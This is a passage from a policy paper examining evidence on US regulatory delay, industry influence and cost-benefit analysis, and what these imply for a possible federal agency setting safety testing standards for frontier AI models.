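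Counting from the proposal weakens this result as evidence for procedure, because it leaves out the first of a significant rule's two White House reviews. Agencies that expect a review may also settle more disagreements in advance, which would make the later stage look quick. Yackee and Yackee partly checked for this by timing some rules from an earlier public notice and got similar results, but agencies issue such notices for only some rules.

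Other counts gave similar results. O'Connell (2007) assembled twenty years of agencies' semi-annual reports on their rulemaking. According to The Regulatory Review, nine of the ten agencies that O'Connell examined closely took less than two years on average to complete a rulemaking. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong's 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

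These datasets mostly begin in the 1980s, after the period in which ossification supposedly set in. To get a comparison from before it, Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. The department manages federal land, parks and wildlife. They split the proposals at the end of 1975 and compared how quickly each group became final rules:

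| Time since proposal | Finished, 1950–1975 | Finished, 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| 1 year | about 90% | about 65% |
| 2 years | over 90% | about 90% |

Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence of a serious or widespread problem is "mixed and relatively weak". Agencies finished most rules within a year even in the later period, and only 17 rules in the whole dataset took five years or more. After 1975, the department also proposed over 50% more rules per year than before and completed 88% of them, almost the same share as in the earlier period.

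But the table also shows a large slowdown, with the share of proposals still pending after 200 days tripling from 20% to 60%. Whether that counts as ossification depends on how long a rule ought to take. Yackee and Yackee took their standard from McGarity, who had contrasted the one to two years the Federal Trade Commission once needed with the five years a later rule might take. They therefore treated rulemaking as ossified if most rules took more than two years. The Interior Department easily met that standard, but a regulator of a faster-moving subject might not.

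Some of the extra time went into explanation. The average final rule from the National Park Service, including its preamble, grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a 1959 rule on two national parks in Utah, the service said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In a 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, near the White House, it spent nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments. Readers of the later rule could at least see why the agency had rejected an objection. The word counts do not show whether the longer explanations led to better decisions.

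The rise in the number of rules is also hard to interpret, because Congress was asking for more of them. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 created a steady stream of decisions about which species to protect, and these took longer than the wildlife agency's other rules. Demand can also jump suddenly. After an explosion killed 78 coal miners in 1968, Congress passed a new safety law, and the Bureau of Mines proposed 44 rules from 1970 to 1972, having previously proposed three or four a year. A serious AI accident could produce a similar burst of work, and averages from quieter years would be little help in predicting how an AI safety agency would cope.

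### Comparisons between US states

States impose different amounts of procedure, so comparing them should make its effects easier to see. Stuart Shapiro's 2002 study matched states with different procedural requirements. According to The Regulatory Review, it found that party politics, not the procedures, affected the pace of rulemaking.

The newest study, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025), used a survey of 1,460 agency leaders from all 50 states. The answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules quickly, and Yackee and Yackee doubt that oversight procedures slow agencies as much as critics fear. But agency leaders may not be the best judges of this, since they may remember finished rules better than dropped ones and have some reason to describe their own agencies as efficient.

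*Rulemaking Speed in the US States* used the largest state dataset, over 250,000 rules issued between 1993 and 2009, and reached a different result. Delays were longer in states with more professional legislatures and in states where the legislature and governor had extensive powers to oversee agencies. Records of rules are better evidence about speed than a survey, but they do not prove that oversight caused the delays, since states with professional legislatures may also regulate more complicated matters. The finding may also be compatible with Shapiro's, because elected politicians who can intervene in a rule might slow it down more than a duty to publish it and take comments.

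### Why the studies disagree

The most direct reply to the reassuring counts is *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012), by Richard Pierce, an administrative law professor who had long accepted the ossification claim. Pierce argues that the Interior study tested the wrong rules. He says believers in ossification think it affects only disputed, high-stakes rules, though they often write as if it affected all rulemaking. These are roughly the hundred or so rules each year that the White House classes as economically significant. Delays to so few rules will hardly change an average over thousands.

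Caputo cites the fine-particle standard that the EPA finished in 2024 after three years and 700,000 comments. This is the kind of rule Pierce has in mind, because the agency was changing one number in an existing standard and did not first have to build a new regulatory programme. The number of comments may exaggerate the work, since agencies can answer similar comments together. Critics of procedure also choose examples like this one because they are extreme. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* makes this objection to several other examples, including a worker safety rule that spent three years under White House review, and argues that ossification is "hardly a government-wide problem".

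Both sides can be right about the rules they have in mind. A testing standard for frontier models would be new, technical, expensive for powerful companies and likely to end up in court, so the record of major rules is the better guide to how long it would take. But Pierce concedes that most studies of these economically significant rules cover only one or a few cases, and that nobody had systematically measured how long such rules take in total.

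Pierce's second objection is that the Interior study and most of the other large counts time a rule only from its publication as a proposal. By then the agency may have worked on it for years, partly because courts reject a final rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it or disclose the data behind it. Pierce cites a 2011 study of 90 EPA rules by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, in which the average rule took about four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. The EPA then kept changing many of the rules for years in response to petitions and lawsuits.

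GAO's figures support this objection. OSHA's standards took 93 months, 54 of them before the proposal. The 16 rules in the 2009 study took a little over two and a half years before the proposal and just over a year and a half after it. In both samples, a count that started at the proposal would have missed more than half of the time.

However, Pierce goes too far in applying the EPA ratio to the Interior Department, estimating that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. The EPA rules set limits on toxic air pollution, which takes far more preparation than writing a rule about park signs. Procedure also doesn't account for all of the time before a proposal. An agency would need to study a hazard before regulating it even if no court or White House office checked its work.

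Pierce also disputes the use of 1975 as the dividing line. Courts had already made rulemaking harder in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 removed some of those burdens by stopping lower courts from demanding oral hearings. If Pierce is right, procedure was not light before 1975, and the comparison could understate its effect.

Pierce would prefer a much older comparison. In 1852 Congress created a board to make steamboats safer, gave it hardly any procedural duties beyond stating its reasons, and did not let courts review its actions. Within five years, by Pierce's account, the board had done what was needed to cut steamboat explosions by 80%. The modern regulator of car safety took almost twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. These are two selected cases from very different times, so they show that a regulator with few procedural duties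 can succeed quickly, but not how often that happens.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as late. Pierce would judge agencies by the deadlines Congress sets, many of which they miss. Counts of finished and overdue rules under the Dodd-Frank Act use the same test. That 2010 law, passed after the financial crisis, required regulators to write hundreds of rules on subjects from bank capital to derivatives. A missed deadline does not show that procedure caused the delay, because Congress may have asked for too many rules at once or allowed too little time for them.

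Potter, a political scientist, argues in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) that agencies sometimes time rules strategically. If an agency holds a rule back until its opponents are weaker, a count of days doesn't distinguish that wait from a delay caused by procedure.

Studies of how long rules take cannot count the rules that agencies never proposed. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that agencies may avoid controversial proposals because they expect trouble, and that the study's data cannot test for this. A commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform says that some agencies have "effectively given up" on meeting their statutory goals through rules, but this is an opinion without a count to support it. Some of the better evidence comes from OSHA, which finished 24 significant standards in the 1980s, 23 in the 1990s and only 10 in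 the 2000s. Its officials said that losing in court had discouraged them from using one way of working faster, but the decline could also partly reflect presidents who wanted fewer rules.

### The pace of AI

An AI safety agency's first major testing standard might take about three to six years from the start of work under ordinary procedure. This is a rough estimate based mainly on GAO's averages for transport and environmental rules, which are the nearest comparisons. The agency would have fewer firms to study than OSHA or the EPA, but less settled science to rely on. Minor amendments might take a year or less from proposal, like most of the Interior Department's rules. A statutory deadline could shorten either process.

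AI models change a great deal over such periods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the time needed for a rule would translate into doublings as follows:

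| Time | What takes about this long | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Two full 90-day White House reviews | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 18 months | Proposal to final rule in the 90 EPA cases | 5 | 32 times |
| 4 years | Average of the 16 rules in GAO's 2009 study | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |
| 7 years | Slightly less than OSHA's average in GAO's 2012 study | 23.3 | about 10 million times |

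The last row is not a believable forecast. It implies that a model that could do a one-hour task at the start could, seven years later, do a task that would take a person more than a thousand years of non-stop work. Nobody has tasks that long to test it on. Growth could also slow if developers ran short of money, chips or electricity, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. The first two rows rest on much shorter extrapolations, and they are enough to show that a model released when a rule becomes final could be very different from the models the agency studied when it wrote the proposal.

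METR's figure also measures capability rather than risk. A model that can finish software tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times more dangerous, because the danger depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has, and whether the harmful act needs something software cannot provide, such as laboratory skill. Risk might hardly change over several doublings, then rise sharply once a model can do one particular thing, such as guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

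How much a delay matters depends on what the rule contains. If a testing standard lists particular tests, new models may soon pass them all, or become dangerous in ways the tests do not cover. A standard that requires developers to look for serious dangers in each new model and report what they find should last longer, but it would be harder to enforce, because a developer could choose easy tests and argue that it had complied.

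In OSHA's first two years, Congress let it adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedure. GAO found in 2012 that the vast majority of those standards had not changed since, despite decades of advances in equipment and machinery. An AI safety agency would have to revise its tests far more often. Even if each revision took only 18 months, at METR's pace every new set of tests would be five doublings out of date when it took effect.

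## Records of who influences rules

Affected firms can lobby an agency during the years it spends writing a rule. Open procedure could limit their influence by making them argue in public, where opponents can answer. It could also give them more chances to get their way, as Bagley suspects. To find out, researchers have counted who contacts agencies and compared drafts of rules with the final versions.

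### Who takes part

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined the EPA's records for the 90 toxic air pollution rules, issued between 1994 and 2009, that Pierce cites as evidence of delay. Before it proposed a rule, the EPA had an average of 170 contacts with the industry it was about to regulate. About half arose from the agency's formal requests for information, and the rest were letters, calls and meetings. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7.

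The EPA did not have to log these contacts, so the true numbers may be higher. Some contacts involved much more than conversation. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document containing a draft regulation and supporting technical data. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started work on the rule.

Banking regulators heard from a similar mix of people about the Volcker Rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that restricts banks from trading for their own profit. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) uses meeting logs that five agencies chose to publish, covering the fifteen months between the signing of the law and the proposed rule. JPMorgan Chase alone appears in 27 meetings. Public interest groups, unions, researchers, interested senators and Paul Volcker together appear in 31. These figures overstate the number of separate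 meetings, because Krawiec counted a group meeting once for each institution present. Nearly all the public interest groups' meetings were also group meetings. By contrast, the head of Goldman Sachs met the chair of the SEC with only two of the chair's senior staff present.

The imbalance is smaller among written comments, at least in the rules that Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied for an article on business influence:

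| Record | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts before the 90 EPA proposals (Wagner and colleagues) | 170 per rule | 0.7 per rule |
| Comments on those proposals (Wagner and colleagues) | 81% | 4% |
| Comments on rules from four agencies, 1994–2001 (Yackee and Yackee) | over 57% | 6%, plus 22% from other non-governmental organisations |
| Meetings before the Volcker Rule proposal (Krawiec) | 93% | 7%, including unions, senators and others |

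The EPA issued 73% of the rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe environmental groups brought most or all of those suits. The groups made sure the EPA wrote the rules but seldom took part in deciding what went into them. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the hurry may have helped industry, since an agency short of time depends more on people who already have the data. Congress should consider this risk if it sets deadlines for an AI safety agency.

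Public interest groups can produce large numbers of comments. Regulators received roughly 8,000 letters before an early study of the Volcker Rule, but 7,316 were nearly identical copies of a form letter. Another 515 private citizens wrote their own. Krawiec found that these letters expressed anger at the banks but did not help regulators settle questions such as which trades the law covered. The financial industry sent far fewer letters, but they were carefully researched. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they enlist more members of Congress, but the members who take part side disproportionately with coalitions led by business.

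### Whether rules change

Lobbying shows that firms tried to influence a rule, but some of that effort may have no effect. Yackee and Yackee studied the effect of almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules. They found that businesses influenced the content of the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. But the rules were low-profile and attracted about 42 comments each. A testing standard for frontier models would get much more attention, and opponents of the developers would be more likely to take part.

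In the EPA study, law students read the EPA's explanation of each final rule and recorded how the agency had responded to the comments it called significant. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. It weakened a rule more often when industry sent more comments (correlation 0.56).

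These numbers are not very solid. The EPA seldom named the commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. The researchers could not separate large changes from small ones. Students who coded the same text often disagreed, especially about changes that strengthened a rule. A badly drafted proposal would also attract more industry comments and need more corrections, which would produce the same correlation without any undue influence.

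Procedure may cause part of the tilt. Courts can reject a final rule that its proposal did not foreshadow, so deleting a requirement is safer than adding one. An agency worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept requests to weaken a rule more readily than requests to strengthen it. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* adds that regulated firms write the vast majority of the detailed comments that agencies must answer to satisfy the courts.

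The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports evidence that agencies do not simply give way to whoever writes most. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Potter found that agencies use their control over the process to insulate themselves from pressure.

Firms get another chance to influence a rule when the White House reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined 1,526 final rules that the White House budget office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. They used software to compare the text each agency sent for review with the text it later published. The agency had already responded to public comments before the review, so any changes probably came from the review.

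Outside groups lobbied the budget office on only 126 of the rules. The text of the lobbied rules that Haeder and Yackee could analyse changed by an average of 18%. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more. In one case, drug companies and their allies lobbied on a rule that affected an asthma drug, and one of them asked for more time. The final version gave the drug another year. The union of Social Security judges also benefited. It lobbied against a plan to take away the judges' control of their hearing schedules, and the plan became a three-year pilot.

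Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant effect when only public interest groups attended, but the data are too thin to show that the White House listens to industry and ignores everyone else. The estimated effect of these meetings was larger than that of industry-only meetings, at about 5 points, with a wide margin of error. Only a handful of cases involved such meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020). The safer conclusion is that industry is often the only group at a meeting, and that rules change more when it is.

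Brian Libgober, a political scientist, has used share prices to estimate what changes to a rule are worth to firms, which counting changed words cannot show. A bank's share price moves when a new rule looks better or worse for the bank than investors expected. Libgober compared banks and other firms that took part in Federal Reserve rulemaking with similar firms that did not, and found that the participants' shares tended to do better when investors learned what was in a rule. This may be because their lobbying worked, but firms may also lobby mainly when they expect to win. In either case, a gain for shareholders is not necessarily a loss for the public, because correcting a needlessly expensive requirement would also raise the share price.

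### Staff who change sides

Officials often move between a regulator and the firms it supervises. They may go easy on a future employer, but they can also impress employers by being good at enforcement, and a bank facing strict rules will pay more for someone who understands them.

The evidence from finance mostly fits the second account. A 2014 study of US bank regulators' careers by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more people moved in both directions between regulators and the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks were hiring regulators as a reward for leniency, departures should have risen when enforcement was weak. A 2015 study of SEC trial lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined firms defending clients against the SEC had been tougher in their cases overall, though the pattern reversed in some subgroups.

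Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner decides alone on an application from a named company, and few outsiders check a decision to grant it, whereas SEC lawyers work in public against opponents who will notice their skill. Staff who license AI models would be in a situation more like the examiners', particularly if the agency kept its reasons for approval secret.

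### What would prove capture

Every result so far is compatible with an honest regulator that learned something from industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a higher standard of proof. A researcher who alleges capture should:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could contradict;
- show that the industry pushed for something else; and
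- show that the push moved policy away from the public interest and toward the industry's.

The EPA study comes fairly close. Congress had defined at least a minimum for the public interest in this case by generally requiring limits for existing plants to match the average of the cleanest 12% in their industry. The contact logs and comments are good evidence of a push. There is also some evidence that the EPA fell short of what Congress required. Courts decided challenges to six of the 90 rules, and environmental groups won five. For example, the EPA had repeatedly declined to limit a pollutant when most plants had no way of controlling it yet.

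Wagner and colleagues did not trace the unlawful parts of those rules to particular requests from industry, and the EPA could have misread the statute on its own. The six cases that went to court are also a poor sample of the 90 rules. For the rest, nobody measured whether the weaker final version protected health less well than the law required. Wagner and colleagues accept that they can't say how much the imbalance affected the substance of the rules.

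They address one objection, that the EPA might have made its proposals too strict on purpose so that it could weaken them later. They think this is unlikely because a court considers each challenge separately and gives an agency no credit for compromising overall. They also found few differences between the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations. If anything, Clinton's EPA was more inclined to weaken rules after industry comments, so a business-friendly president does not explain the pattern.

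Haeder and Yackee's study falls much further short of the test, though they did not set out to meet it. They do not discuss what the public interest required of each rule. They measured how much the text changed, but left to future work whether the change made the rule stricter or looser. An 18% change could include a new safeguard. Their results are good evidence that lobbying is associated with changes to rules at the White House, but they do not by themselves show that the changes harmed anyone.

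The test works less well when there is no rule to examine. *Ex Parte* (2014), Susan Webb Yackee's article on lobbying before agencies propose rules, argues that interest groups sometimes use early contacts to keep an issue off an agency's agenda. If an AI developer persuaded an agency not to propose a testing standard, there would be no draft to compare with a final version and perhaps no public record of the conversation.

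### Influence as information

Regulators have good reasons to talk to the firms they regulate. The EPA had to find out what the cleanest plants in dozens of industries could achieve, and the plants' owners had most of the data. The agency itself started more than a third of its informal written exchanges with industry. One official said that working from textbooks would produce ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

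The records cannot show whether an industry comment informed an agency or misled it. In a hypothetical case, an AI safety agency proposes a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer comments that the test gives false alarms and attaches results in which harmless models fail it. The agency drops the test. A researcher would code this as a weakening change after an industry comment, whether the developer had reported all its results or only those that supported its comment.

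Regulators need someone outside the industry who can check its claims. In the EPA's case, some state regulators supplied permits they had already issued to plants, so the agency could see which controls were in use without relying on the owners. Many states also argued for stricter limits in their comments. The AI agency would need something similar, such as independent laboratories that could run the disputed test on the same models. Without such a check, its staff might accept as much bad advice as good from developers and be unable to tell which was which.

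### Evidence from AI

In an early study of industry influence on AI policy, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 2024 about how US regulation might be captured. The experts worried mainly that industry would bring about weak regulation or none, or would steer regulation toward some goals at the expense of others. The channel they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider. Such interviews help researchers decide where to look, but they record what experts believe and do not measure how policy changed.

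Tran and colleagues collected 40 sets of comments on AI submitted to 10 federal agencies, some on proposed rules and some on general requests for information. After removing short comments and duplicates, they used language models to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did.

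Comments from businesses cited less evidence overall than others of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. About half of the cited research papers were preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, but every type of commenter used them. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture in AI policy.

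This is encouraging about comments, but the method misses several ways a developer could gain an advantage. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length, which doesn't account for the possibility that companies write longer ones. They also removed attached reports, where a company might put its most technical material. More importantly, citations are a poor measure of what developers can offer, because a developer's most valuable evidence may be unpublished results from its own models, and a comment that relied on them might cite nothing. Finally, Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it.

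Some of their other results suggest a narrower concern. All types of commenter cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations. An official who followed the references in those organisations' comments could read the same organisation's view several times. Tran and colleagues also cite work by Yew and Judge, who show how technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that suit AI firms. Such a claim might be accurate and still push an agency away from binding rules.

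Comment files can also leave out most of industry's advantage. In the EPA records, industry's lead over public interest groups was about 20 to 1 in comments and over 200 to 1 in contacts before the proposal. If AI rulemaking follows the same pattern, a reassuring result from comments would be weak evidence about the earlier meetings. The APA does not require agencies to disclose those meetings, and Krawiec could count such meetings only because financial regulators had disclosed their logs voluntarily.

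### Features of the AI industry

Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely: fast innovation, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

A handful of AI developers can coordinate more easily than thousands of small businesses, and each has more to gain from lobbying. Rivalry between them may offset this. Haeder and Yackee expected the White House to intervene less when lobbyists disagreed, since any change would anger one side, though their results on this were mixed. Developers with strong safety programmes might want a testing standard that their competitors would struggle to meet. But rivals do not always lobby against each other. Hedge funds competed with banks' trading desks, which the Volcker Rule restricted, yet they asked regulators to read the rule narrowly because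 banks also invested in hedge funds. AI developers have similar ties to cloud companies, chip makers and investors.

However, a small industry is easier to watch. An agency that dealt with ten developers could publish a log of every meeting with little effort.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that developers would be the main source of capture. It describes technology companies as "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, though it acknowledges that large ones have often turned existing regulation to their advantage. The companies' past restraint in lobbying is weak evidence about frontier AI, because few of them have faced a licensing system that could shut out new competitors. The paper also expects pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers,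 doctors and media companies. These groups could counterbalance the developers, but they could also capture the agency themselves by getting it to restrict useful models in the name of safety.

An agency would have to recruit many of its technical staff from developers, and many would later return to them. The studies of bank regulators suggest that this need not make the staff lenient. But a departing SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms, so offending one matters little. If only five or six companies train frontier models, an official who offends one loses access to a large share of the best-paid jobs in the field. Secondments, in which a company lends staff to the agency and expects them back, create the same conflict more directly. Rules that keep officials off cases involving a recent or likely employer would help, but in such a small field they could leave the agency with nobody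 qualified to do the work.

The EPA could learn about a factory from state permits or the factory's filter supplier. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased one or to the records of its training. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, got early access to OpenAI and Anthropic models through voluntary agreements with both companies. A body that depends on such agreements has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies, even if none threatens to withdraw. A legal right to inspect models would remove much of that pressure and let the agency check developers' claims against its own tests.

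A contact log is probably the cheapest of the changes these studies point to. Wagner and colleagues suggest that agencies record their contacts with interest groups before a proposal and after a final rule. An AI safety agency's log would also need to cover licensing, and it should record what each side asked for. The Volcker Rule logs often gave only the names of those present and the subject of the meeting, so a researcher could count the meetings but could not tell whether the regulators had agreed to the requests.

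## Checks on the accuracy and cost of impact analysis

Developers would also supply many of the cost figures in an AI rule's impact analysis. Courts have struck down major rules because they found the analysis inadequate, so an agency has to be able to defend these figures. Past analyses give some idea of how accurate the figures are likely to be.

### What an impact analysis contains

President Reagan ordered agencies in 1981 to compare the costs and benefits of every major rule, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 12866 (Bill Clinton, 1993)*. President Clinton's 1993 order replaced Reagan's and is still the main source of this requirement.

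President Biden raised the threshold for a full analysis from $100 million to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump restored the old figure in January 2025 by revoking Biden's order, according to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*. A rule below the threshold can also qualify under the definition OIRA uses if it would materially harm competition, jobs, public health or a sector of the economy. A testing standard that cost $30 million a year might therefore need a full analysis if it drove small developers out of the market. Rules that remove requirements need one too, and Crews finds that they make up a large share of the 243 planned rules above the threshold.

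The agency starts by describing the problem and the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Suppose developers would spend $60 million a year on safety tests anyway, and the rule would raise this to $100 million. The rule then costs $40 million a year, and its benefit is only the extra safety that the added tests provide. The agency also compares the rule with alternatives, such as weaker tests or a reporting requirement alone. It puts a dollar value on as many effects as it can, including a standard amount for each death avoided, and describes the rest in words.

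The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to do impact analysis in Circular A-4. OMB (2023) issued a revised version in November 2023. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives the view of one of the draft revision's eight peer reviewers, who supported a revision with some caveats. Executive Order 14192, signed in January 2025, directed OMB to withdraw the new version and reinstate the 2003 version.

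The choice between the 2003 and 2023 circulars matters a great deal for distant harms because they discount, or reduce the value of, future costs and benefits at different rates. The 2003 circular told agencies to use 3% and 7% a year, and the 2023 one generally used 2%. Preventing a $1 billion loss thirty years from now is worth about $550 million today at 2%, $410 million at 3% and $130 million at 7%.

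Even for rules with large net benefits, Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to issue ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation and to stay within a cost allowance. In 2025 agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones, for net savings of $211.8 billion, according to Americans for Prosperity's *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted significant rules and found 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory. Both groups campaign for deregulation, and the savings figure excludes any benefits the public lost when the rules were removed.

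A new AI safety agency would have no old rules of its own to repeal. It could show that its testing standard was worth having and still be unable to issue it, unless the standard fell under the order's national security exemption or OMB let the agency count another agency's repeals.

Impact analysis is cheap compared with the rules it covers. In 1997 the Congressional Budget Office examined 85 analyses from six agencies and found that they cost about $570,000 on average, with the most expensive at over $6 million. Their duration is more worrying for AI, since they took three years on average. Much of the work overlaps with the rest of a rulemaking, however, so the analysis adds less than three years of delay.

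### Predicted and actual costs

Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson made the best-known comparison of predicted and actual costs in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). They collected 28 rules, mostly from the EPA and OSHA, whose actual costs someone had later measured, and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

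Harrington and colleagues warned that agencies that overestimate a rule's total cost may also overestimate its benefits, so a cost overestimate does not by itself show that the rule was a better bargain than expected. For EPA and OSHA rules, their study found that estimates of unit costs, such as the cost per factory or per tonne of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. Much of the error in the totals came from quantities. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to spend $1 million each, but only 600 do so because the others already had the equipment or ignored the rule. The actual cost is $600 million instead of $1 billion, but the rule has also cleaned up 400 fewer factories than the agency expected.

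Unit costs were lower than predicted for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Firms that could choose how to comply found cheaper methods that the agency had not foreseen.

Later studies tried to compare benefits as well. OMB looked at 47 rules in 2005 and concluded that agencies overstated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they understated it. Harrington examined 61 rules the following year and found errors in both directions, with no clear bias. When EPA economists later went back to a handful of their own agency's rules, they had trouble finding out what firms had actually spent. None of these samples is random, because researchers can only study rules with usable records, and firms seldom keep separate accounts of what one rule cost them.

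Other studies examine whether agencies do the analysis properly. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley scored 74 EPA analyses for a 2007 article and found that over 70% gave no figure for net benefits. Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the wider evidence in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008). They concluded that analyses often fell short of basic standards and found little evidence of a substantial general effect on decisions. Scorecards of this kind check whether an analysis has the right parts, but not whether its numbers are accurate.

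Impact analysis has changed some decisions. In the mid-1980s EPA economists calculated that the health benefits of removing lead from petrol far exceeded the refiners' costs, and the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90%, further and faster than it had planned. The economists had good data on how blood lead levels followed petrol sales. An AI safety agency would have much less data on catastrophic misuse.

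For AI, errors in quantity could easily be in the opposite direction. If a rule covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, cheaper chips will bring more developers under it each year, and the agency may underestimate the total cost. Meanwhile, the cost of each test could fall as developers automate testing. When California's privacy agency narrowed its automated-decision rules, its estimate of their total cost fell sharply.

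### The asbestos ban

*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) is the standard example of a court cancelling a health rule over its costs and benefits. The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, and in 1989 it used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 cancer cases, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

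Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. They objected mainly that the act required the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, while the EPA had compared its ban mostly with doing nothing. They wanted the agency to work through the milder options, such as warning labels and limits on use, and show why each would fail. They also faulted the EPA for saying too little about the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might stop cars less well.

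The figures for individual products were especially damaging. Banning asbestos roof shingles would have cost $23 million to $34 million and saved about a third of one statistical life, or $72 million to $106 million per life. The court remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people over the same period than the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The EPA had quantified benefits only up to 2000 and mentioned later ones without a number. The court said that unquantified benefits may tip the balance in a close case but cannot outweigh a large gap between quantified costs and benefits. Under that approach, an AI safety agency would probably lose in court if it put a dollar figure on developers' costs but not on the rare catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

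The EPA did not repair the analysis and try again, though it could have, and for the next 25 years it completed no new ban on an existing chemical under that section of the act. In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to consider cost only when choosing a restriction, not when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. In March 2024, 35 years after the first ban, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. Industry groups sued again. The agency told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan in July.

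Not every asbestos death since 1991 can be blamed on the court. Lawsuits by victims were already driving manufacturers away from asbestos, and some of the products at issue were small sources of exposure. The statute's requirement to prove that every weaker option was inadequate also did more damage than the duty to count costs. Any agency would struggle to meet that test, and for frontier models the list of weaker options is almost endless. Congress could require an impact analysis for AI rules without including that test.

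### Shareholder nominations and the costing of financial rules

In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down an SEC rule that Congress had expressly authorized a year earlier. The rule would have let shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company for three years list their own board candidates on the company's ballot. The SEC's governing statute required it to consider effects on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation", and the court read this as a duty to assess the rule's economic consequences.

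The SEC had argued that costs would be limited because boards might choose not to oppose candidates nominated by shareholders. The court found no evidence for this. Commenters had described election contests that cost companies up to $14 million, but the SEC neither estimated the expense nor explained why it could not. It also relied on two studies that the judges found unpersuasive, despite other studies that pointed the opposite way, and barely addressed the concern that unions and public pension funds would threaten nominations to win favours.

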